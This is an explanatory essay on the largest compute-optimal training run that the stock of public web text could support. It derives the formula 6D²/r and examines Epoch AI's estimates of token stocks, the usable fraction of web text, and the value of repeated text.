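# How much training compute the stock of public text can support

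## The question and the quantities behind it

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of it. Developers have improved them largely by using bigger models, more text, and more computation. A company can buy more chips to get more computation, but more text is harder to get because people have written a finite amount and only part of it is public. If a developer trained one model on all the usable public text, how large could the training run be before text, rather than computing power, limited it?

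The best-known answer is about 5e28 arithmetic operations (a 5 followed by 28 zeros), from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimated training run above 1e26 operations, 1/500 of that amount, was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025.

The answer is also conditional on how much public text exists, how much of it is worth using, how much a model gains from repeated text, and how the developer divides computation between a larger model and more text. The first three determine the effective stock of text, and the 90% interval that Villalobos and colleagues gave for that stock alone spans a factor of ten. For the fourth, they assumed a compute-optimal run, meaning one that gets the best possible model from a fixed amount of computation. Developers seldom train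 the models they deploy that way, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less computation to run afterwards. So the figure, called the text ceiling here, is the training compute of a hypothetical compute-optimal run that would need exactly the effective stock of public text.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, or 4 bytes of storage, though the exact rate varies with the text and the software that splits it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages with 16.2 billion words in 96 gigabytes, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.7 words and 4.2 bytes per token. A stock of text therefore contains about 25 to 40% more tokens than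 words. This difference matters when comparing estimates, but it is small next to the other uncertainties.

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and N is the number of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Almost all of the public text is used in this phase, and the ceiling applies to pretraining.

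Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 1.7 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens is about 18%.

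An epoch is one complete pass over the training text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses U for the number of unique tokens and D for the number of tokens processed in training, so D is U times the number of epochs. Two epochs over 10 billion unique tokens make 20 billion processed tokens. The distinction matters because processing a repeated token takes as much compute as processing a new one, but the benefit depends on whether the model has processed the token before.

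### Why training costs 6 operations per parameter per token

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed, and the similar abbreviations for the two are often confused. The training compute C of a model is the number of FLOP used to train it, and there is a simple way to estimate it.

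Consider one parameter and one token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how the error would have changed if the numbers inside the model had been slightly different. Each layer of the model needs two results from it. One concerns the layer's inputs, and the layer before needs that result to carry on the same calculation. The other concerns the parameters themselves, and it tells the training algorithm which way to shift them. Both take a multiplication and an addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP and the total is 6. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper about models of satellite data, spells out the same count for a whole layer: three matrix products, each costing twice as many FLOP as the layer has parameters.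 Over all parameters and all tokens this gives

C = 6ND

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 1e9 × 20e9 = 1.2e20 FLOP. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, runs at 30% of its peak of 125e12 FLOP per second. At that rate, a single V100 would need 37 days to train the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, multiplies 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens by 6 to get 3.14e23 FLOP for GPT-3. The text ceiling of 5e28 FLOP is roughly 160,000 times as much.

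The formula 6ND omits part of the compute used by attention, the operation that compares each token with the others in the same passage. This part grows with the length of the passage, not with the number of parameters. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, its ratio to the rest of the compute is about the passage length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values with which it represents each token). With their passages of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, the ratio is 5%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared 6ND with a full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. But for a model 8,192 wide, the omitted part would equal the rest of the compute at about 98,000 tokens per passage. No estimate of the ceiling is accurate to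 within 10%, though, so 6ND is easily accurate enough for this purpose.

Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, use only some of their parameters for any given token. The unused parameters require no compute, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Epoch AI also counts them this way.

### Why a budget has a best split

The formula for C prices a run without saying how good the resulting model will be. For that, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve to the losses. Such a curve is a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and proposed this form:

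L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after training. E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable; even a perfect predictor cannot know whether the next word will be "big" or "large". A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training text, which shrinks as D grows. Together the two penalties are the reducible loss. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters reduces the size penalty by only 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the data penalty by only 18%.

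Now fix the budget. Since C = 6ND, a developer with a set number of FLOP who wants twice the parameters has to accept half the tokens. Here is what the fitted formula gives for three ways of spending the 1.2e20 FLOP from the example above (rounded):

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 200 billion | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.75 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
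| 10 billion | 2 billion | 0.16 | 1.02 | 2.87 |

The small model has too little capacity to make use of its plentiful training data, while the large one has been trained on very little. The formula gives a minimum loss somewhere between the two sizes, and experiments show one too. When Hoffmann and colleagues varied the model size at each of nine fixed compute budgets, the measured losses formed a clear valley.

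The bottom of the valley lies where

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At that point, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter reduces the first penalty by as much as it increases the second. Because a and b are close to each other, the best N and the best D each grow roughly with the square root of the budget C. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) still repeats it.

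The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is only approximate. For the budget in the table, the fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at about 0.7 billion parameters and 29 billion tokens, which is closer to 40 tokens per parameter than to 20. That loss is only about 0.005 lower than in the middle row, so choosing 40 instead of 20 hardly affects the quality of a model this size, but it doubles the number of tokens needed per parameter.

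All the runs behind the loss formula used less than one epoch of data, so D means fresh tokens, and the fit doesn't cover repeated ones. The text ceiling is also about 85,000 times the training compute of Chinchilla, the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their predictions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9e23 FLOP. The team warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, and saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets than a straight extrapolation implies. If so, large runs would need even more text than the formula predicts.

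The best split of a compute budget between model size and training data determines how much text that budget requires. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares this requirement with the supply by dividing the available text by the compute-optimal amount. Compute is the scarce input when this ratio is above 1, and text is when it is below 1. The text ceiling is the budget at which the ratio equals 1, provided that the available text includes any extra value gained by repeating it.

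### Where the question came from

Under the scaling advice of 2020, text was not an obvious constraint. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and found that the need for data grew only as C^0.27, where C is training compute, so a run with 100,000 times the compute would need about 22 times as much text. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, which meant the same run would need about 316 times as much. They supported this with Chinchilla, which beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on a broad set of exam questions (67.6% against 60.0%) with a quarter of the parameters, over four times the text and about the same compute. Within months people were asking whether there was enough text to keep scaling this way. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist estimated that good text would run out at a model just 1.6 times the size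 of Chinchilla. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, then modelled the growth of the stock and of training datasets. They put high-quality text at about 9 trillion words and expected developers to exhaust it before 2026. Their June 2024 revision also estimated how large a training run the stock could support. By then other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections such as books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold, and that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Villalobos and colleagues now estimated an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of 5e28 FLOP, and expected developers to reach that level in 2028.

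## From a number of tokens to a number of FLOP

Two relations turn a stock of text into an amount of compute: the definition of tokens per parameter, r = D/N, and the cost formula, C = 6ND. A developer who has D tokens and has settled on a value of r will train a model with

N = D/r

parameters. Substituting this for N in the cost formula gives

C = 6D²/r

where D is the raw stock S, cut down to the usable fraction q and multiplied by the repetition multiplier m:

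D = S × q × m

Suppose the public stock is 500 trillion tokens and 20% of it is usable, which leaves 100 trillion unique tokens. If repetition makes them as useful as three times as much fresh text, D is 300 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 15 trillion parameters, and training it takes 6 × 15e12 × 300e12 = 2.7e28 FLOP.

With r fixed at 20, the formula shortens to C = 0.3 × D². It gives these ceilings:

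| Effective tokens | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3e27 |
| 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.7e28 |
| 400 trillion | 20 trillion | 4.8e28 |
| 500 trillion | 25 trillion | 7.5e28 |
| 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | 3e29 |

The model in the middle row would have about 115 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues extended their projections almost this far in 2022. By one of their three methods, a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3e28 FLOP. For the same number of tokens, the formula with r = 20 gives 1.4e28 FLOP, which is slightly higher because their projection has 21.6 tokens per parameter.

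D in this calculation is the number of effective tokens, and a run that repeats its text processes more tokens than that. Suppose a model makes five passes over the text and each repeated token is worth half a fresh one. Each unique token then counts as three effective tokens, but the model processes it five times, so the actual run takes 5/3 as much compute as 6D²/r gives for a model of that size. The text ceiling is the compute needed for an equivalent run on fresh text, and the actual run would need somewhat more.

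### The argument as five premises

Written out in full, the argument for a figure such as 5e28 FLOP goes like this:

1. There is a finite stock of public human-written text, and researchers can estimate its size (S).
2. Some fraction of that stock is worth training on (q).
3. Training on the same text again counts for something, so the usable text is worth m times its own length in fresh text.
4. Developers keep to a given number of tokens per parameter (r), which for a compute-optimal model is about 20.
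5. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

These premises imply that the largest compute-optimal run the text can support takes 6(S × q × m)²/r FLOP. This step is just algebra, so the answer can be wrong only if a premise or an input value is wrong.

The formula for training compute in premise 5 is the most reliable of the five premises, with errors of around 10% unless the passages are very long. Measurements can support or undermine the first three premises, which are claims about text and how models learn from it. Premise 4 is different because developers choose r. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, so developers of widely used models often choose a higher value.

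Villalobos and colleagues knew this but still assumed compute-optimal training, because they wanted to know about the most capable model that a given budget could produce. They also observed that developers depart from the optimum mostly with their smaller models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on nearly 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 10 times. For a largest run with 5 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, Villalobos and colleagues put the ceiling at about 6e27 FLOP.

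The ceiling also depends on the unstated condition that one developer puts all of the usable text into one run. If rivals each held part of the text exclusively, each would have a lower ceiling. A developer with half the text would have a ceiling a quarter as high.

### Reproducing 5e28 and 8e28

Villalobos and colleagues used the same formula the other way round. They wanted to project how much text the largest future runs would need, so they started from compute and solved for tokens:

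D = √(20C/6)

They also used it to guess the size of training sets that companies had kept secret. Estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at around 5e25 FLOP each, which the formula converts to about 13 trillion tokens. That was close to the largest datasets other developers had disclosed by then, such as Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens.

A run of 5e28 FLOP is a thousand times larger than one of 5e25, but it needs only about 32 times as much text, or 408 trillion tokens. The 5e28 figure is the best known, and it comes from two curves that Villalobos and colleagues drew, one for the effective stock of text and one for the size of training datasets. The curves met in 2028 at around 4e14 (400 trillion) tokens. Converting that to compute gives 4.8e28 FLOP, which rounds to 5e28.

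Their headline estimate of the stock, however, is 300 trillion tokens, which would support only 2.7e28 FLOP, a little over half of 5e28. Villalobos and colleagues give the 300 trillion and the 5e28 a few paragraphs apart in an online summary of the paper, so a reader could easily mistake one for the basis of the other. The difference is probably due to growth in the stock between the date of the estimate and 2028. At 7% a year, the growth rate Epoch AI has estimated, 300 trillion tokens become 393 trillion in four years.

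A second figure, "up to 8e28 FLOP" from a stock of 500 trillion tokens, comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), which examines what might limit the size of training runs this decade. A footnote gives the direct calculation. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens correspond to 25 trillion parameters, and 6 × 25e12 × 500e12 = 7.5e28 FLOP.

The main text of the article uses another method. The largest training sets known at the time had about 15 trillion tokens, so using the whole stock would mean 30 times as much data. A compute-optimal model would also have 30 times as many parameters, so training it would take 30 × 30 = 900 times the compute. A compute-optimal run on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.75e25 FLOP, and 900 times that is 6.1e28, which is less than 7.5e28 because the factor of 30 is rounded. The stock is about 33.3 times as large as the dataset,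 so the run would take about 1,111 times the compute, or 7.5e28 FLOP.

This shortcut works only if the run being scaled up is itself compute-optimal. Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, is not. It was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, using only about 6.3e24 FLOP. Multiplying that by 1,111 gives 7e27 FLOP, the compute for a larger run that still has 214 tokens per parameter, because scaling tokens and parameters in proportion preserves their ratio.

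Two calculations from Epoch AI start with nearly the same raw stock but reach very different results because they adjust differently for quality and repetition. Villalobos and colleagues put the raw stock of text on the indexed web (the pages that search engines list) at 510 trillion tokens, which their adjustments reduce to 300 trillion. In the 2030 article, Epoch AI divided by 5 for quality and multiplied by 5 for repetition, which leaves the effective stock as large as the raw one. This is generous, since it treats five passes over a text as equivalent to one pass over five times as much fresh text. The resulting effective stock is 1.7 times as large as 300 trillion, and the compute ceiling is 2.8 times as high.

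The article's overview also gives the stock as 500 trillion *words*, while the detailed section gives it in tokens. "Words" must be a mistake, because the underlying estimate is in tokens. 500 trillion words would be about 625 trillion tokens, enough for 1.2e29 FLOP, which would raise the compute ceiling by more than half.

### Why text counts twice

Doubling the text quadruples the ceiling on training compute. The model has twice as many tokens to process, and the developer also has to double the model's size to keep the same number of tokens per parameter, so each token takes twice as much compute to process. If the model stayed the same size, the compute would only double.

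The number of tokens per parameter enters the formula just once. With the amount of text fixed, a developer who doubles r has to halve the model. The number of tokens does not change, but each costs half as much, so the ceiling halves. Starting from 400 trillion tokens and r = 20:

- 800 trillion tokens at r = 20 allow 40 trillion parameters and 1.9e29 FLOP.
- 400 trillion tokens at r = 40 allow 10 trillion parameters and 2.4e28 FLOP.
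- 800 trillion tokens at r = 80 allow 10 trillion parameters and 4.8e28 FLOP, the same compute as at the start.

Economists would express this with elasticities. The elasticity of the ceiling with respect to an input is the percentage by which the ceiling changes when that input rises by 1%. Taking logarithms of the formula makes the elasticities easy to read off:

log C = log 6 + 2 log S + 2 log q + 2 log m − log r

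The compute ceiling has an elasticity of 2 with respect to the raw stock, the usable fraction and the repetition multiplier, and −1 with respect to tokens per parameter, r. These elasticities are exact only for small changes. Overestimating the stock by 10% makes the ceiling 21% too high, and overestimating r by 10% makes it 9% too low.

Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a large error in the token count becomes a much larger error in compute. Villalobos and colleagues thought that between 10% and 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, was good enough for training. That range is a factor of 4 in tokens and a factor of 16 in FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of the data available by 2030, including images, video and audio, runs from 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, which is a 51-fold range in tokens and about a 2,600-fold range in compute.

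The exponent of 2 comes from an empirical finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that the best model size and the best amount of text grow at about the same rate as compute increases. If the text that a compute-optimal run needs grows as C^b, the compute that a stock can support grows as D^(1/b). Their three methods gave values of b of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, so the exponent on D is between 1.85 and 2, and doubling the text multiplies the compute it can support by 3.6 to 4. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated b at 0.27 in 2020. If they had been right, the exponent would be 3.7, and doubling the text would multiply the compute by 13.

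New writing raises the compute ceiling slowly, even though the ceiling scales with the square of the stock of text. If the stock grows 7% a year, the ceiling rises about 14% a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Compute-optimal runs growing at that rate would need twice as much text each year as the year before.

### Three different limits

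People use "ceiling", and sometimes "data wall", for three different limits. One is the text ceiling, the size at which an efficient run uses all the effective text. Another is the saturation point, beyond which extra compute no longer improves the model. The last is a physical maximum, the largest run possible with the available electricity and chips. The formula 6D²/r gives only the text ceiling.

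Beyond the text ceiling, a developer with more compute can still get a better model by training a larger one on the same text. The improvement per FLOP is smaller than it would be if the text could grow too. The total improvement is also limited, because extra parameters reduce only the size penalty. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the size penalty is about 45% of the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model, and the data penalty is the other 55%.

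Villalobos and colleagues used a formula of this kind, with revised values, to estimate the saturation point for a stock of 300 trillion tokens. Larger models could bring the same gains as scaling up compute-optimal training by up to 100 times, but reaching those gains would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the text ceiling. That puts the saturation point at very roughly 3e30 to 3e31 FLOP. They called this a toy model, and it assumes that a curve fitted to training runs on fresh text still holds for models far larger than would normally be trained on that much text.

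Experiments with repeated text suggest that saturation can come much sooner. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and fitted a curve to the losses. For a fixed 0.5 billion unique tokens, the best use of a growing compute budget was to increase model size and the number of epochs together, keeping 16 to 22 tokens per parameter. This worked up to 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, within the range of sizes and epochs they tested, more compute made the predicted loss worse.

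That best run takes about 2.6e18 FLOP, while a single pass over the same text at 20 tokens per parameter would take only 7.5e16. Most of the gap is the benefit of repetition, which the text ceiling already includes. At 5.3 epochs the repeated tokens were worth on average about half as much as fresh ones, which makes the effective stock about 1.6 billion tokens and the text ceiling 7.4e17 FLOP. The saturation point was about 3.5 times as high as that ceiling, far below the factor of 100 to 1,000 in the toy model.

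We can't assume that ratio holds for models 100,000 times larger, and the training method also matters. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so reduces memorisation of the training text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual amount of weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of epochs. With up to 30 times as much weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the predicted limit to 3.27. The saturation point of a stock of text therefore depends on the training method, and better methods can move it or replace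 it with a gradual levelling off.

Electricity, chip production and delays inside the computers also limit the size of a training run, however much text is available. In its 2030 article, Epoch AI projected that by 2030 a company drawing on data centres across the United States could find enough electricity for a run of between 2e28 and 2e30 FLOP, and that chip production would allow between 1e29 and 5e30. It estimated that delays would limit runs to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP, because a model has to process its batches of text one after another and each batch takes a minimum time. Given all these limits, Epoch AI judged that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is four times the best-known text ceiling. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 816 trillion effective tokens, twice as many as Villalobos and colleagues expected to exist in 2028.

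## How many usable tokens exist

Nobody has counted the world's public text, so researchers estimate S from things that are easier to count. Villalobos and colleagues took the indexed web as their stock and calculated

S = pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

The number of pages is by far the hardest of the three to pin down.

### Counting pages with a search engine

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index with a method that van den Bosch and two colleagues published in 2016. If a word occurs on one in 10,000 pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 25 million results for it, then the index has about 250 billion pages, assuming the word is equally common there. An estimate from a single word is noisy, so they used 100 "pivot words", from very common to rare. They took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a set of cleaned English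 web pages described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

The other two inputs are less uncertain. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected since 2007, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text (95% interval 6,100 to 8,200). A token is about 4 bytes (2 to 5). So

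250e9 × 7,000 ÷ 4 = 4.4e14

or about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is the median of a simulation that drew each input at random many times. Villalobos and colleagues don't explain why it is 17% higher than the simple product, but lopsided input intervals are the likely cause. They modelled the inputs as log-normal, which puts the median of each one at the geometric middle of its interval. For bytes per token that middle is 3.2, not 4, and for pages it is 346 billion, not 250 billion. With 3.2 bytes per token the product is about 550 trillion, and with both middles it is about 770 trillion. Neither matches 510 trillion exactly, but both move the answer in the right direction. A gap of 17% in tokens is worth 36% in FLOP.

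The interval for S matters much more. At the published ratio of 0.59 effective tokens per raw token (300 trillion from 510 trillion) and 20 tokens per parameter, 130 trillion raw tokens support a training run of 1.8e27 FLOP, and 2,100 trillion support one of 4.6e29 FLOP. The uncertainty about S alone therefore changes the ceiling by a factor of about 260, and most of that uncertainty comes from the page count.

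Several details of the page count could each move the ceiling noticeably:

- Google's programming interface, which Villalobos and colleagues used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page. With the lower counts, the ceiling would be a quarter as high.
- Their reference list includes a 2024 article that puts Google's index at 400 billion documents. That is well inside their interval, but it would raise the ceiling by a factor of 2.6.
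- About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while another survey found that English makes up only about 20% of web content. Using the lower share would make the web 2.25 times as large. Villalobos and colleagues thought this too small to change their conclusions, which were mainly about dates, but it would raise the ceiling fivefold.

### What counts as public text

Common Crawl is a much smaller stock than the indexed web. It has over 250 billion page captures, the same number as the estimate for Google's index, but it captures many pages repeatedly and has only about 75 billion distinct addresses. At 7,000 bytes each, those hold 130 trillion tokens, which matches the estimate for Common Crawl by Villalobos and colleagues (100 to 260 trillion). Common Crawl also misses sites that assemble their pages dynamically and anything behind a login, according to Educating Silicon's *How much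 LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024).

For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023 and counted 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents. This collection, DCLM-Pool, includes junk and repeated captures, so it is larger than the stock of distinct text it contains.

The whole web, including closed platforms such as Facebook, is at the other extreme. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that figure to earlier years by the number of internet users, and added up the yearly totals. The result was 3,100 trillion tokens (1,900 to 5,200 trillion). They treated it as an upper bound on the indexed web because much of this text is not public.

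The last column below applies the same ratio, 0.59, to all four stocks, as if they were equal in quality and had the same share of duplicates.

| Stock | Raw tokens | What it includes | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | Distinct addresses in one archive | 1.8e27 |
| DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion | Every capture before 2023, repeats included | 6e27 |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | Pages that search engines list | 2.7e28 |
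| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | Closed platforms as well as open pages | 1e30 |

The indexed web is closest to the ordinary meaning of "public text". A developer can download Common Crawl today but would need its own crawler to collect the rest of the indexed web.

### Menus, adverts and copies

DCLM-Pool also provides a check on the amount of text per page. It has 1,200 tokens per document, fewer than the 1,750 that 7,000 bytes would give at 4 bytes per token. The difference probably comes from how the text was extracted. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found that these contain menus, adverts and other irrelevant text. Penedo's and Li's teams both extracted the text from the original pages instead. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that taking all the text on each page gave about 100 billion Portuguese tokens per crawl,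 while using a program that tries to keep only the main text gave 45 billion.

The interval of 6,100 to 8,200 bytes per page reflects only how the average changed between 2013 and 2021, so it doesn't cover this choice. At 1,200 tokens per page, Google's 250 billion pages would hold 300 trillion tokens instead of 440 trillion, and the compute ceiling would be about half as high.

Many web pages also contain the same or nearly the same text, such as a standard licence, a reposted article or a template with a few words changed. Epoch AI, in its 2030 article, described its 500 trillion tokens as the stock after deduplication (the removal of copies), but its calculation only counts each page once and doesn't remove text repeated across different pages. Google leaves some pages out of its index for quality reasons, which may remove some copies, though nobody outside the company knows how many.

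A single crawl is probably the best comparison for Google's index, because both are snapshots of the web. In the Portuguese data, deduplication within each crawl removed 40% of the pages. If the same share of the text in Google's index were copies, the 300 trillion tokens would shrink to 180 trillion, and the ceiling would fall by another 64%.

The same text also often appears in more than one crawl or published dataset. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, 32% of the texts from ordinary web pages and 58% of those from PDFs appear in at least two of 26 crawls. For a Tamil language model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) combined sources with an estimated total of 65.5 billion Tamil tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 18.6 billion. Adding up the advertised sizes of public datasets can therefore overstate the supply several times over.

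### The evidence for 10 to 40%

Villalobos and colleagues based their range for q, 10 to 40% of deduplicated text with 95% certainty, mainly on two experiments.

Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb from the English pages in Common Crawl, using simple rules to remove pages with extreme lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. After deduplication, 5 trillion tokens remained. Models trained on RefinedWeb did better than models trained on The Pile, a well-known curated collection. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the filtering had reduced the data by around 30%, but the RefinedWeb paper reports a reduction of 50.8% from filtering alone and 75.4% from filtering and deduplication together.

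The other experiment, in *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested whether text that has already been through such filters can be cut further. A 52-billion-parameter model ranked passages by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is low when the model predicts a passage well. The researchers then trained 124-million-parameter models on different parts of the ranking and tested them on other web pages. Keeping only the middle half, without the passages that were easiest and hardest to predict, lowered the test perplexity by 0.97% compared with keeping everything. Keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Every model processed about 33 billion tokens, so the models with less text repeated it more often, with about nine passes over half the text compared with 4.4 over all of it.

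These gains are small, since a 1% reduction in perplexity lowers the loss by only 0.01, and they come from small models. Still, the experiment shows that removing half of the filtered text did not make the models worse.

In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues explain the low end of their range by saying that ordinary filters reduced Common Crawl to 20% of its original size and that pruning by perplexity then halved that to 10%. They seem to have misread Marion and colleagues, who used a random sample of about 20% of a Common Crawl snapshot to save computation. The size of that sample doesn't measure how much of the web is worth using. If we start instead from the 49% of tokens that survived RefinedWeb's filters, keeping the middle half by perplexity leaves about 25% of the original tokens, and keeping the middle 30% leaves about 15%.

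Finished datasets point to lower values. Li and colleagues reduced DCLM-Pool to DCLM-Baseline, an English dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Most of that reduction came from removing repeated captures and other languages rather than low-quality text. At 1,200 tokens each, Common Crawl's 75 billion distinct addresses hold about 90 trillion tokens, of which about 40 trillion would be English. DCLM-Baseline is 9% of the English total and RefinedWeb is 12%. Both datasets exclude copies but the total does not, so the share of deduplicated text that their filters accept must be higher. The range of 10 to 40% is therefore plausible, even though the argument for its low end is wrong.

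With 510 trillion raw tokens, and repetition making each usable token worth three, the ceiling ranges 16-fold, from 7e27 FLOP at q = 10% to 1.1e29 FLOP at q = 40%. If S and q are independent and log-normal, combining their intervals gives a 90% interval for the effective stock that spans a factor of about 14. Villalobos and colleagues gave 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, a factor of ten, so their interval is somewhat too narrow even without the uncertainty about repetition.

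The corrections for extraction and copies partly cancel against a more generous q. The following table gives three ways of getting from web pages to unique usable tokens, again counting each as three effective tokens:

| Calculation | Unique usable tokens | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 510 trillion raw tokens, 20% usable | 102 trillion | 2.8e28 |
| 300 trillion extracted tokens, less 40% copies, 49% usable | 88 trillion | 2.1e28 |
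| 300 trillion extracted tokens, of which 9 to 12% survive as in the finished datasets | 28 to 37 trillion | 2.1e27 to 3.7e27 |

The first two calculations nearly agree, but this is partly luck, because the second applies rates from Portuguese and English text to the whole web. The third gives about a tenth as many FLOP as the first. How much weight it deserves depends on what text the makers of those datasets discarded.

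### What rejected text is worth

Multiplying S by q treats text that passes the filter as fully useful and the rest as worthless. The RefinedWeb experiments don't support such a sharp division, because models still learned from raw text, though less well than from filtered text. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens each, and the average score on six tasks was 52.7% with raw text, 54.3% with filtered text and 56.2% with text that was also deduplicated.

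The way researchers choose filters is also biased, because they usually test them when text is plentiful and discarding it does no harm. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, participants get a pool of text 57 times larger than the amount they train on, so it makes sense to be very selective. A developer who had already used all the best text would instead have to choose between rejected text and another pass over text the model has seen many times.

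The size of a finished dataset partly reflects how much text its makers wanted, because they adjust their standards to the amount they need. Penedo and colleagues were aiming for 3 to 6 trillion tokens. They found that combining their filters with those of an older dataset, C4, might give slightly better text, but judged that this would remove too much text for them to reach their target.

Training sets have grown since then. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* notes that the developers of two 2025 models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, disclosed training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. That is about as many tokens as the strictest calculation in the table gives for the entire indexed web. Some of the training tokens may not be human-written web text, but it still seems unlikely that the two companies had nearly exhausted the web. They more likely used looser standards than those behind RefinedWeb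 and DCLM-Baseline.

A better model would give rejected text some value w, as a fraction of the value of accepted text. The usable stock is then

S × (q + (1 − q) × w)

With q = 20%, counting each rejected token as w = 0.1 of an accepted one raises the usable stock from 20% to 28% of S and nearly doubles the compute ceiling. With w = 0.25, the ceiling is four times as high. Even a low value per rejected token has a large effect because 80% of the text is rejected.

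But w could also be zero or negative. Villalobos and colleagues interpreted the pruning results as showing no benefit from using the rest of the text instead of repeating the best part. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar point, citing other researchers' experiment in which two passes over the better half of a dataset beat one pass over all of it. At two passes, though, repeated text is still nearly as good as new text. Estimating the ceiling requires a comparison at the scale of trillions of tokens after five or ten passes, when another repeat is worth much less. Until someone runs that comparison, w is a guess. The right value of q probably rises as good text becomes scarce.

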